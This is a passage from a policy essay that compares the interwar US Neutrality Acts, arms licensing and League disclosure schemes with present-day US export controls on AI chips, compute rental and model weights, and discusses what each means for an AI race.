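### Embargoes on every country at war

The embargo in the 1935 Act was the opposite of what Stimson had requested. When war broke out between foreign states, the Act said that the President "shall proclaim such fact", after which nobody could export arms to any of them, directly or through a neutral port. Roosevelt could not exempt a victim of attack. Many Americans believed that the arms trade had helped to draw their country into the First World War, and the automatic rule was meant to prevent a repetition by leaving firms no war profits to protect and the President no chance to take sides.

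Congress changed the rule three times in the next four years.

| Act | Arms for countries at war | Other goods and loans |
|---|---|---|
| August 1935 | Banned | No restriction |
| February 1936 | Banned | Loans to belligerent governments banned |
| May 1937 | Banned; the President could extend the ban to civil wars | Loans banned; "cash and carry" for other goods at the President's discretion, until May 1939 |
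| November 1939 | Allowed on cash-and-carry terms | Loans banned; cash and carry for all goods |

Cash and carry was an attempt to keep the trade while preventing incidents that could lead to war. Once the President had applied it under the 1937 Act, a shipment could not leave an American port until a foreign buyer owned all of it. The seller had to swear to customs officers that no American still had any interest in the cargo. The President could also list goods that American ships were not to carry. If a submarine sank the cargo, the loss would be foreign property, probably in a foreign ship, and Washington would have no claim to pursue. The ban on loans meant the buyer had to find the money first.

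When the President proclaimed a war, the 1937 Act also automatically voided every existing arms licence for the countries involved, so a firm could not escape the embargo by collecting licences in advance.

### Ethiopia and the uncontrolled raw materials

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and two days later Roosevelt proclaimed an embargo on arms for both countries. Italy hardly needed imported arms because it made its own rifles, guns and aircraft. It did have to import nearly all its oil and much of its copper, but Americans could still legally sell it both, because Congress had declined to give the President power over raw materials when it passed the Act.

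Roosevelt tried to fill the gap by warning Americans that they dealt with either side at their own risk. On 30 October he added that he did not believe they would want "abnormally increased profits" from prolonging a war. Hull made similar appeals to exporters. The League's sanctions against Italy also left out oil, partly because its members expected American companies to replace any oil they stopped selling, and the United States could in turn cite the League's inaction as a reason for its own.

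Congress faced the same choice again in 1937 and expressly excluded raw materials from the arms embargo. A likely reason is that far more Americans earned a living from oil, cotton and copper than from arms. The cash-and-carry rules could cover those goods, but a belligerent with money and ships could still buy them.

### China and Japan: a war without a proclamation

Full-scale fighting between Japan and China began in July 1937, but neither government declared war. By then the Act applied only when the President "shall find" that a state of war existed, and Roosevelt never made that finding. In September he barred government-owned merchant ships from carrying arms to either country and warned other American ships that they would do so at their own risk. He announced that the question of applying the Act would remain "on a 24-hour basis" (Roosevelt, in *Statement on the Transportation of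 Arms and Munitions to China or Japan*).

The usual explanation for not applying the Act is that an embargo would have hurt China more, because Japan had a large arms industry and China did not. But some Americans argued that Japan had already cut China off from imports, so applying the Act would hurt only Japan. The monthly licence figures could have strengthened their case. In March 1938, officials licensed arms worth $893,983 for Japan and only $176,044 for China.

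Before the figures came out, Green called in the Chinese ambassador and suggested that American firms with Chinese orders apply for their licences within the next few days, to raise China's total before publication (Green, in *Memorandum of Conversation*). The ambassador agreed to see to it if there were any such orders. China stood second among all buyers in the June figures, but its embassy was still complaining about the monthly statistics, and an official replied that the department would probably publish them quarterly instead (Yost, in *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief*). The officials in charge of a licensing system designed to expose the arms trade were now trying to influence what the public would conclude from it.

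American aircraft continued to reach China. In *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Controls*, Green counted 51 planes exported there after the start of 1940, including four fighters and 30 combat trainers. Roosevelt had brought about much of what Stimson wanted in 1933, at least in aircraft, by leaving the Neutrality Act unused while the moral embargo kept new aircraft from Japan.

### Whether equal treatment favoured the aggressor

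A government that plans a war can build factories and stockpile arms before starting it, while its victim may begin to buy only when the danger is obvious. An embargo imposed on both sides at the outbreak therefore stops the victim from buying arms but has little effect on the aggressor. An aggressor that expects such an embargo may even find war more attractive. Hull had argued for a discretionary embargo on related grounds. Without one, he wrote, the country's diplomats would be trying to stop a war while the government could not join others in cutting off the weapons (Hull).

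Events in September 1939 supported this argument. The State Department's *Supplement to the Pamphlet, "International Traffic in Arms"* (1939) announced on 5 September that the department would issue no arms licences for Germany, France, Poland, Britain, India, Australia or New Zealand. Germany had its own arms industry, and the British navy would have stopped American cargoes from reaching Germany anyway. Papers Past's *Armament Trade* (1939) reported that France had obtained licences that year for far more equipment than American firms had yet shipped. Congress repealed the arms embargo two months later.

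Spain is a harder case for the defenders of equal treatment than Ethiopia, because an American embargo could not treat the sides equally when other suppliers did not. The embargo of January 1937 applied to both sides, but Germany and Italy were helping the rebels, and the Spanish government depended more on what it could buy. European governments had all declared that they would not intervene, but men and supplies "continued to pour into Spain" for both armies, according to the American Journal of International Law.

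Defenders of the embargo replied that it was meant to keep the United States out of war, and that naming an aggressor was the first step into one. A president with discretion would come under pressure from allies, voters and arms firms, whereas a fixed rule would leave them nobody to persuade. The Nye Committee's letters give that argument some weight. The Ethiopian case is also stronger evidence against the short list of embargoed goods than against treating both sides equally. If the embargo had covered oil and copper for both countries, it would have hurt Italy far more than Ethiopia.

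Any such rule Congress chose would favour some countries over others, even if it named none, because countries differ in what they have to import. Cash and carry helped states with money and merchant ships, which meant Britain in the Atlantic but Japan in the Pacific.

The embargo was also a weak check on escalatory pressure because it did not apply until a war began. Before then, registered firms were entitled to licences to sell to both sides of a rivalry. The prospect of an embargo gave every government that relied on American suppliers a reason to order early. The German threat was an obvious cause of France's large orders in 1939, but the risk of an embargo would also have made it unwise for a country in France's position to wait until war broke out.

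### From a duty to license to the power to refuse

The Board continued after the embargo ended because the U.S. Congress' *Neutrality Act of 1939* re-established it, but its duty to issue licences ended soon afterwards. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress let the President prohibit or curtail exports of military equipment whenever national defence required it. The power also covered the machinery, tools and materials needed to make such equipment, according to the text quoted in the Federal Register's *Administration of Section 6 of the Act* (1940). Regulations published by the US State Department allowed a licence only when the President had determined that the export would not harm national defence.

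Officials could now refuse a sale and control raw materials, two powers that Congress had withheld in 1935. Congress granted them so that the United States could keep scarce supplies for its own rearmament.

President Truman was still issuing lists of arms on the National Munitions Control Board's recommendation after 1945. Congress repealed the section that had created the Board on 26 August 1954, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Information on shipments to be given Chairman of National Munitions Control Board*. Under the present law, the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*, the President is "authorized to control" the trade, so nobody has a right to a licence. The duty to register survives, and an edition of the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* from around 1990 made registration a general condition for considering a licence application.

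The power to refuse a licence is less useful when officials have no time to examine applications. *Arms Exports* (1987), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found that the successor office handled about 26,000 applications and similar requests in 1977 and more than 49,000 in 1986. The office had around 30 staff throughout this period, ten of whom could approve licences. In 1986, that meant nearly 5,000 cases for each of the ten, or about twenty every working day.

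### An automatic rule for AI suppliers

A rule modelled on the Neutrality Acts would settle in advance what AI suppliers must stop selling in a crisis. Suppose two countries go to war and the United States is neutral. Once the President proclaimed that a state of war existed, American firms would stop shipping AI chips to both countries, cloud companies would stop renting them compute, and frontier developers would close the accounts of both governments and their armed forces. Existing licences would lapse on the same day, as arms licences did under the 1937 Act. Officials would use a register of suppliers to identify which companies to notify.

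The rule could work faster than an arms embargo. An embargo doesn't stop a buyer from using rifles it already has, but a developer can cut off access to a model on its own computers within minutes. Buyers could still use chips already delivered and model weights already downloaded. A government that expected the rule would therefore buy chips early and prefer models it could run itself, and its rivals would see it stockpiling.

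Deciding which AI goods to embargo would raise the same problem as oil and copper did. A ban on AI systems built for weapons would be easy to justify but would miss most of what an army might use, since a general-purpose model can help with logistics, intelligence or cyberattacks. A ban on all chips, compute and models would cover those uses but also disrupt hospitals and banks in both countries.

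Choosing what triggers a modern embargo would also be difficult. China and Japan fought for years without the United States finding that they were at war, because the decision lay with President Roosevelt and he did not want to make that finding. A modern rule could depend instead on a public event, such as a UN Security Council resolution, but the Council's permanent members can veto resolutions. A trigger that nobody can block may also impose an embargo that no government wants.

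The largest difference is that Congress wrote the Neutrality Acts for wars that the United States was not fighting. In a crisis between the United States and China, the AI developers' own governments would be the rivals. Cutting off exports to the other side would be an ordinary hostile measure, and each developer could still supply its own government, as it could under a treaty modelled on the 1925 Convention.

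None of the well-known controls on AI exports works automatically in this way. American rules on advanced chips rely on licences that officials may refuse, so they resemble the system of 1940 more than that of 1935. Other American export laws do have automatic triggers. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a statute obliged President Clinton to cut off arms sales, government credit and some technology exports to both countries. American wheat growers stood to lose sales to Pakistan, and Congress exempted farm credits within about two months. By October it had let the President waive most of the other sanctions.

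## Export licensing for AI chips, computing services and models

The law that grew out of the Neutrality Acts still governs American arms exports, but AI chips come under a separate system for dual-use goods, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can refuse a licence, as American officials could from 1940, and since October 2022 it has used that power to keep the best AI chips from China. The policy has changed repeatedly. In less than two years, BIS announced a worldwide licensing system, dropped it, opened the way for Chinese companies to buy chips it had previously denied them, and then restricted their ability to rent chips abroad.

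### How BIS decides on a chip

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a number. Advanced chips are under 3A090, and computers containing them are under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running large models, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower the figure by quoting a different speed. Since October 2023, the main threshold for data-centre chips has been a TPP of 4,800.

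The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one here is D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which also may not freely buy data-centre chips. The group includes China, and for this purpose China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

BIS considers the buyer's ownership as well as its address, so it treats a company in Germany with a parent in Shenzhen as Chinese. The exporter must also consider what the buyer will do with the chips, because some uses require a licence even when the country and the company do not.

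If an export needs a licence, the result depends heavily on the review policy. Officials weigh each application on its merits under "case-by-case review", but under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy for one country, without changing the list of controlled goods. The Neutrality Act of 1935, by contrast, left officials almost no power to refuse a licence.

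Most of these chips are made outside the United States. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, but American law still covers it under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. AI chips made in Taiwan usually depend on American design software or machinery, so the US government can claim authority over a sale between two foreign companies. No interwar government had a comparable power, so those that stopped selling arms to China in 1919 had no legal authority over Czech rifles.

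### The Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. With some exceptions, it would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Close allies could have bought them fairly freely, while most other countries would have faced limits on quantity. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule also covered the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers do not release the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

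The rule included weights because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but running a finished copy takes far fewer. A government that controls only chips can stop a rival from training a model, but the rival can still obtain a trained one if someone sends the weights abroad. Under the rule, an American developer that wanted to keep its best model in a foreign data centre would have had to show BIS where the weights were going and who could access them.

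Chip makers and friendly governments protested. The governments' position resembled that of the arms-importing states in 1925. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule remained in the regulations, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 and deleted most of its provisions, including the entry for model weights (4E091).

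The weights control therefore never operated, and nobody can say how well it would have worked. Its fixed threshold would have been a weakness. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer training operations, so increasingly capable models would have fallen below the threshold unless BIS lowered it.

### Why published weights escape licensing

Even the Diffusion Rule applied only to closed weights. American export regulations have long excluded software and technical information already published without restriction. If a developer puts a model's weights on a public website, a laboratory in Beijing can lawfully download them.

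The exclusion follows partly from how licensing works. Officials examine a transaction that has an exporter, a buyer, a description of the goods and a destination, much as the British authorities would have examined an order for 10,000 rifles under the 1925 Convention. A published file has no particular buyer, and officials have no later shipment to stop, because each person who downloads the file can copy it for others.

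The United States once kept encryption software on the same munitions list as tanks. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, federal courts began to treat source code as speech, and by 2000 the government had largely stopped requiring licences for publicly available encryption code. A ban on publishing model weights would probably face the same free-speech objection, though weights are harder to describe as speech because people do not read them.

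Such a ban on publication would also bind only the United States. The best models whose weights anyone can download are now Chinese, and they would remain available.

Foreign users can also reach finished models remotely, which licensing barely restricts. A company in China can send questions to a model running on a computer in Virginia and receive answers without having a copy of the model. BIS has historically not counted this as an export if the foreign user cannot download the software. American developers have set their own limits instead. OpenAI cut off developers in China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies abroad that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. These refusals resemble the moral embargo of 1938, except that the firms adopted them as company policy and can drop them the same way.

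### Chip sales to China for a share of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China, and the government issued the export licences. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, later that year, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share.

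A rule of 15 January 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), made these sales possible. It moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and had to be on sale already in the United States. The exporter had to certify that:

- American customers would not wait longer for their own orders, and factories would not divert capacity from them
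- shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of shipments to customers in the United States
- the Chinese buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States

An H200 bound for Shanghai thus had to travel from Taiwan to America first. There it faced a 25 percent import tariff, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The detour probably served a legal as well as a technical purpose, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

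The arrangement gave the government a financial interest in the trade it was policing. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If customs officers valued them at the sale price, the tariff would have brought in about $600 million. A percentage charge discourages sales a little, but it does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese developer. When an official refuses a licence, the government also loses the tariff revenue.

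The January rule left a presumption of denial in place for Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese developer could therefore win approval for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia. It needed no approval to rent computing power from someone else's data centre in Malaysia.

### The rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access

BIS had created that opening itself. It advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning was that the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results. This did little harm when customers rented a few processors to host a website, but it mattered much more once they could rent enough to train a frontier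 model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the nationality of a data centre's customers part of the licensing decision. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Officials review applications case by case.

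Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share a workload over a network. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video on a social media site, because BIS considers that they do not threaten national security in the same way.

A second part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high. Sales to American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports them. A third part makes it harder for a designer in a restricted country to get advanced chips made abroad by claiming they are not for data centres.

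BIS issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. (Under an executive order, government documents now call AI "super intelligence".) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a rule written this way. The arrangement suggests that the White House no longer regards chip licences as a technical matter for the Commerce Department.

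### One data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 H200s for a data centre near Singapore and plans to rent all of them to a developer in Beijing. The chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 15.8 million.

Before 19 November, the Diffusion Rule formally required a licence to ship the chips, but BIS had promised not to enforce the rule, so the supplier could ship them without one. The Malaysian company could then give the developer remote access, and the developer could train a model on chips that BIS might have refused to let it own, with neither having to tell the US government.

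The supplier now needs a licence for two separate reasons. The chips are going to Malaysia, and the tenant using them will be a Chinese company with access to more than the permitted amount. The supplier has to look into who owns the tenant, directly or indirectly, because a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese. If BIS refuses the licence, the supplier cannot ship the chips.

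| Situation | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New order of 1,000 H200s, all for the Beijing developer | No licence enforced | Licence for Malaysia and for the Chinese tenant |
| The operator already has the chips and switches to the Beijing developer | No licence | The operator needs a licence |
| The operator was already renting them to the developer | No licence | Licence within 90 days to continue |
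| New order, but the developer can use only 500 chips | No licence enforced | Licence for Malaysia only |
| The data centre is in Norway | No licence enforced | Licence for the Chinese tenant only |

The second row is the most ambitious. The Malaysian operator may never have dealt with an American company, yet it must apply to Washington before changing its tenant. If it ignores the rule, BIS can stop its suppliers from selling it more chips, which is a serious threat to a company that will want the next generation of them. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and other penalties.

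Enforcement will depend on knowing who is behind a rental contract. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not who is using it. The operator's records show who the users are, but an operator that wants the rental income has a reason to keep those records vague. The Munitions Control Board had much the same problem with arms firms that kept their own records.

### Smuggling and the gap between models

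The chip controls have never stopped all prohibited exports. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to send at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China and other destinations using false shipping papers. Prosecutors said others involved had replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand.

Court cases cannot show how large the whole trade is. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

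The mismatch alone proves little. Taiwan records the next country on a server's route, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia will always appear in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell. The price is better evidence, because the figures for Malaysia and Indonesia imply $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary servers and about right for machines full of AI chips. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, so it benefits from a dramatic finding, and its statement that the public figures are infallible goes too far. But a large illegal trade is the simplest explanation for servers at that price entering China through third countries.

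The November rule changed companies' behaviour within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for related projects, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to the news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this business may move to the United States rather than disappear, because a Chinese company can still build a data centre there and use it from China.

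It is too early to see an effect on Chinese models. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may start to train their models at home and use data centres abroad only to run them. Training would then depend on Chinese chips and whatever foreign chips reach the mainland.

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. For most of the four years that controls have been in place, Chinese developers could rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones at home, so the gap does not show the effect of strict controls. It might have been smaller with no controls or larger with strict ones, but there is no comparison case to test either possibility.

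### Congress and Beijing

Congress may soon take some decisions away from BIS. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equivalent chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200. The defence bill has become law every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail alone have a better chance of passing as part of it.

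In 1935 Congress required officials to license arms exports for nearly everyone, but it may now require them to refuse licences for chip exports to China. A legal ban has an advantage that defenders of the Neutrality Acts would have recognised, because neither a foreign leader nor a chip company can persuade the president to lift it. It would also stop him from offering Blackwell chips in return for a Chinese concession.

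China has its own controls, which differ in part from the American ones. It requires export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and since 2020 it has restricted the export of recommendation algorithms, which the November rule exempts. China also controls imports. After the United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, China held back most of the chips. About 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and did not explain why.

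Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, and every H200 in a Chinese data centre is one less order for a Chinese chip maker. Some American supporters of the sales had hoped for this effect, arguing that Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia chips would stay dependent on them. The stock in Hong Kong suggests that the Chinese government understood the argument.

### Equal treatment and one-sided controls

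The Neutrality Acts and the AI controls use similar paperwork for opposite purposes. The embargo of the 1930s applied equally to both sides in a war. It often favoured one of them in practice, but nobody justified it as a way to make the United States stronger than Italy or Ethiopia. BIS openly aims to keep the United States ahead. Its January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and the rule's conditions are meant partly to keep China's computing capability below that of the United States.

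The limit on H200 shipments to China is a ratio with no maximum, so it does not limit the AI race. China may receive no more than half as many H200s as American customers do, so its permitted number rises whenever American purchases rise. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 also fixed a ratio, 5:5:3 in battleships for the United States, Britain and Japan, but it set a maximum for each fleet as well. The H200 ratio also understates the American share, because American developers can buy Blackwell chips and Chinese developers cannot.

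One-sided controls have a practical advantage over equal ones because the government imposing them gains from them. The United States does not need China's agreement, and it has a strong incentive to close loopholes. The 1925 Convention, by contrast, failed largely because each producer feared being the only one to restrain itself.

### Whether a longer lead slows the race

Chip controls arguably ease the race by lengthening the American lead, which gives Washington the option of caution. An American developer that spends three months testing a dangerous model will lose first place if Chinese developers are two months behind, but will still be well ahead if they are a year behind. Controls also reduce the number of competitors near the frontier, and so the number of companies whose mistakes could be catastrophic. A government that can grant or withhold chips also has something to offer in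 negotiations.

Each step of this argument is sound, but the argument concerns a country's lead rather than a company's. A developer loses customers and investors to the next company, which is usually American. If China were a year behind and a second American developer one month behind, the leading developer would lose its lead by waiting three months unless its American competitor also waited. Only the government can make both wait, and a longer lead over China is useful for safety only if it does. The Trump administration has shown little wish to use that lead to allow more caution, and it softened its order on reviewing new models for fear of losing America's lead.

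The opposing case is that a country which expects to lose its supply will hurry. It may stockpile chips, pay smugglers, subsidise domestic factories and spend less time on safety because it feels it is falling behind. Once its own factories are good enough, Washington also loses the ability to slow it down. The League's commission gave a similar warning in 1921 about abolishing private arms firms.

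The most alarming precedent is the American use of export licensing against Japan. Congress created the power to refuse licences in July 1940, and officials soon used it to restrict Japan's purchases of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal, then of all scrap iron. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Japan's leaders calculated that their reserves would last about two years, and decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies while they still had fuel to fight with. Historians disagree about how much the oil cut-off contributed to the war, since Japan had been expanding by force for a decade. But it clearly made Japan's leaders think they had less time to decide.

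The danger is smaller with chips than with oil, because a navy burns its oil, whereas a chip delivered last year will still work next year. China is losing ground to a rival with newer chips, but it is not running out of chips. It has also been trying to build a domestic chip industry since well before 2022, so the controls did not start that effort, though they made it more urgent and guaranteed it customers.

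The evidence from 2026 fits the pessimistic case slightly better. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing did not relax its own policies in return. After more than three years of restrictions, it seems to have concluded that a later president may reverse the change. Controls may still give the United States a few years, because advanced chips are very difficult to manufacture and other American rules keep the best chipmaking machines from China. Whether those years slow the race depends on how the United States uses them.

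### American developers need no licence to race

Licensing acts almost entirely on one of the four channels of escalatory pressure, supply to rivals. There it is stronger than anything governments managed between the wars. BIS can refuse a sale, follow a chip through several countries and, since November, look at who is using it. These rules would have made business much harder for the Vickers agent who promised Chile twice as much as Peru.

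The government's dependence on its suppliers also hinders export licensing less than it did between the wars. Interwar arms firms relied on foreign orders to stay in business, but Nvidia does not rely on China to survive. Its licensed sales there, $2.4 billion in a quarter, are small compared with its worldwide revenue of $57 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

Export licensing does not restrict claims about the threat a rival poses, and it may even encourage them. Because the policy aims to keep the United States ahead, every strong Chinese model becomes politically significant. A developer can cite such a model as proof that the controls are too weak and, in the same testimony, as a reason not to regulate American companies. The developer would benefit both from tighter controls, which would hold back its foreign competitors, and from being left unregulated itself.

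Export licensing also doesn't restrain a company that trains and runs its models in the United States. An American developer can buy ten times as many chips as it used for its last model without asking BIS, and the rules help it to get them. Under the January rule, a chip maker could sell to China only after certifying that the sale would not delay any American order. Under the November rule, an American company can still receive chips in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company needs. It may also find operators there eager to sell chips that their Chinese tenants can no longer rent.

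## Disclosure: from arms trade statistics to AI transparency laws

Disclosure was the interwar remedy for arms firms exaggerating what rival countries were doing, which export licences did nothing to stop. If every government published what arms it bought, sold and made, salesmen and shipbuilders would find it harder to frighten their customers. According to *Data for Peace* (Lincove, 2018), many supporters of disarmament sincerely believed that such figures could influence leaders and public opinion. AI developers now have disclosure duties too, under laws written mainly to prevent accidents and misuse.

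### The League's year-books

The *Statistical Year-Book of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition* was in its eleventh year by 1935. The October 1938 edition covered sixty countries and sixty-four colonies, protectorates and mandated territories. League officials copied the data from trade statistics that each government already published, mostly customs returns. They arranged the figures by type of goods and trading partner, then converted the totals into gold dollars so readers could compare countries.

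Customs headings were often unsuited to measuring the arms trade. In the introduction, the League of Nations admitted that governments shared no classification of arms, so the same gun could be listed as a sporting gun in one country and a weapon of war in another. Explosives often appeared under chemicals, and few countries separated those meant for shells from those meant for quarries. As a result, a government's stockpiling of explosives could look like growth in its chemical industry.

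Trading partners were nearly as hard to identify. If a Czech factory sold machine-guns to Peru and shipped them through Hamburg, Czechoslovakia might record the destination as Peru, where the guns would be used, or as Germany, where it had consigned them. Peru could likewise record the guns as coming from Czechoslovakia or Germany. If the two governments chose differently, their figures would not match, even if both had reported honestly. The 1925 Convention had relied on readers comparing exporters' figures with importers', but the League called the scope for such comparisons "somewhat limited". Figures for AI servers shipped from Taiwan to China have the same defect today.

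Detailed national statistics also appeared so late that for some countries the 1938 edition had only monthly or quarterly totals for 1937, usually without destinations. A reader might have to wait for the 1939 edition to learn where guns shipped in early 1937 had gone.

The official returns omitted illegal trade altogether. For countries that the peace treaties had forbidden to trade in arms, the general summary counted only sporting weapons. The Nye Committee found that German companies had made and exported military powder from 1924, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Nobel in Britain and Du Pont in the United States knew about this, but nobody told the State Department.

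The largest gap was still production, the omission that arms-importing states had complained about in 1925. The League's separate *Armaments Year-Book* described the forces and defence spending of sixty-four countries, but these figures did not show how many guns factories had made. In 1934 the United States proposed to fill the gap.

### The American draft treaty of 1934

In May 1934 the American delegate to the Disarmament Conference, Norman Davis, offered to work out an international system for regulating the manufacture of arms as well as the trade in them. A memorandum of 15 June, printed in the League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934), made limits on the type and number of weapons the main basis for control. The full draft that the United States presented on 20 November omitted these limits and let governments make as many weapons as they liked, provided they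 reported them. Omitting the limits allowed negotiators to continue while the wider conference was deadlocked, but it later gave the British their best argument against inspection.

Under the draft, reprinted in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume III* (1936), each government would license every maker of military weapons, warships and military aircraft for up to five years at a time. Each government would also report on state arsenals and private firms, and on weapons for its own forces and for export. The reports would go to a Permanent Disarmament Commission in Geneva, on which every member government would have a seat.

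Suppose the British army ordered 500 machine-guns from Vickers on 10 January 1936. Vickers would immediately tell the government, which would tell the Commission by 9 February. The Commission would publish figures on the quarter's orders by the end of June. Britain would report the finished guns in its production figures for the year, due by the end of March 1937. If the buyer were Chile, the Commission would also receive a copy of the export licence before the guns left Britain. The Munitions Control Board's annual report, by contrast, left out guns made for the American army.

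The Commission could send inspectors to each member country every year or more often. They would examine official documents and question officials and private citizens under oath. An investigation based on another country's complaint needed the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members.

Inspectors could not demand technical designs, production costs, stocks of raw materials, plans for expanding a factory, or a firm's correspondence with prospective customers. The Nye Committee was finding its best evidence in such correspondence that autumn. The inspectors might have established how many aircraft Boeing sold to Canton, but they would not have read the letter about the sale's effect in Nanking.

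In October 1934 Hugh Wilson, who led the American delegation in the talks, wrote in *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State* that the draft's inspection clauses seemed "overbalanced and out of focus" in so limited a treaty. He kept them because he thought France and the Soviet Union wanted inspection more than anything else in the draft. He also thought inspection was less dangerous in a treaty that did not limit arms, since the worst that inspectors could find was a false report.

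The American armed services were more concerned. The War Department wanted to exempt weapons that a state made for its own forces and to keep inspectors in capital cities, where they would see only documents and witnesses. The Navy had similar doubts. Secretary of State Cordell Hull reported these objections in the State Department document *The Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, but he had already authorised Wilson to present the draft without the changes the services wanted.

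### Why the talks of 1935 stalled

The conference's arms committee met on 14 February 1935 and unanimously took the American draft as its starting point. Britain's opening statement was "a severe shock to the meeting", according to the US State Department's summary of Wilson's telegram. Britain was willing to disclose totals after the event, but would not disclose individual orders or let inspectors into its factories.

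As Wilson reported on 20 February, the French proposed that each government publish yearly estimates of the weapons it intended to make and their cost. They later asked for a further notice before work began on a few especially important weapons. Publishing official figures before weapons are made, rather than after delivery, gives neighbouring governments time to negotiate. A French delegate told the Americans that advance notice of warship construction would slow a naval race.

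Britain accepted advance figures for planned spending but not for planned quantities. Britain, Italy and Japan rejected any disclosure of orders and proposed quarterly totals by value. Such totals would not have shown the number or type of weapons, since the same sum could buy many light guns or a few heavy ones. The smaller producers Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and Czechoslovakia would report orders only with safeguards against unfair competition. Czechoslovakia proposed that the Commission keep documents about orders confidential unless the government concerned agreed to publish them.

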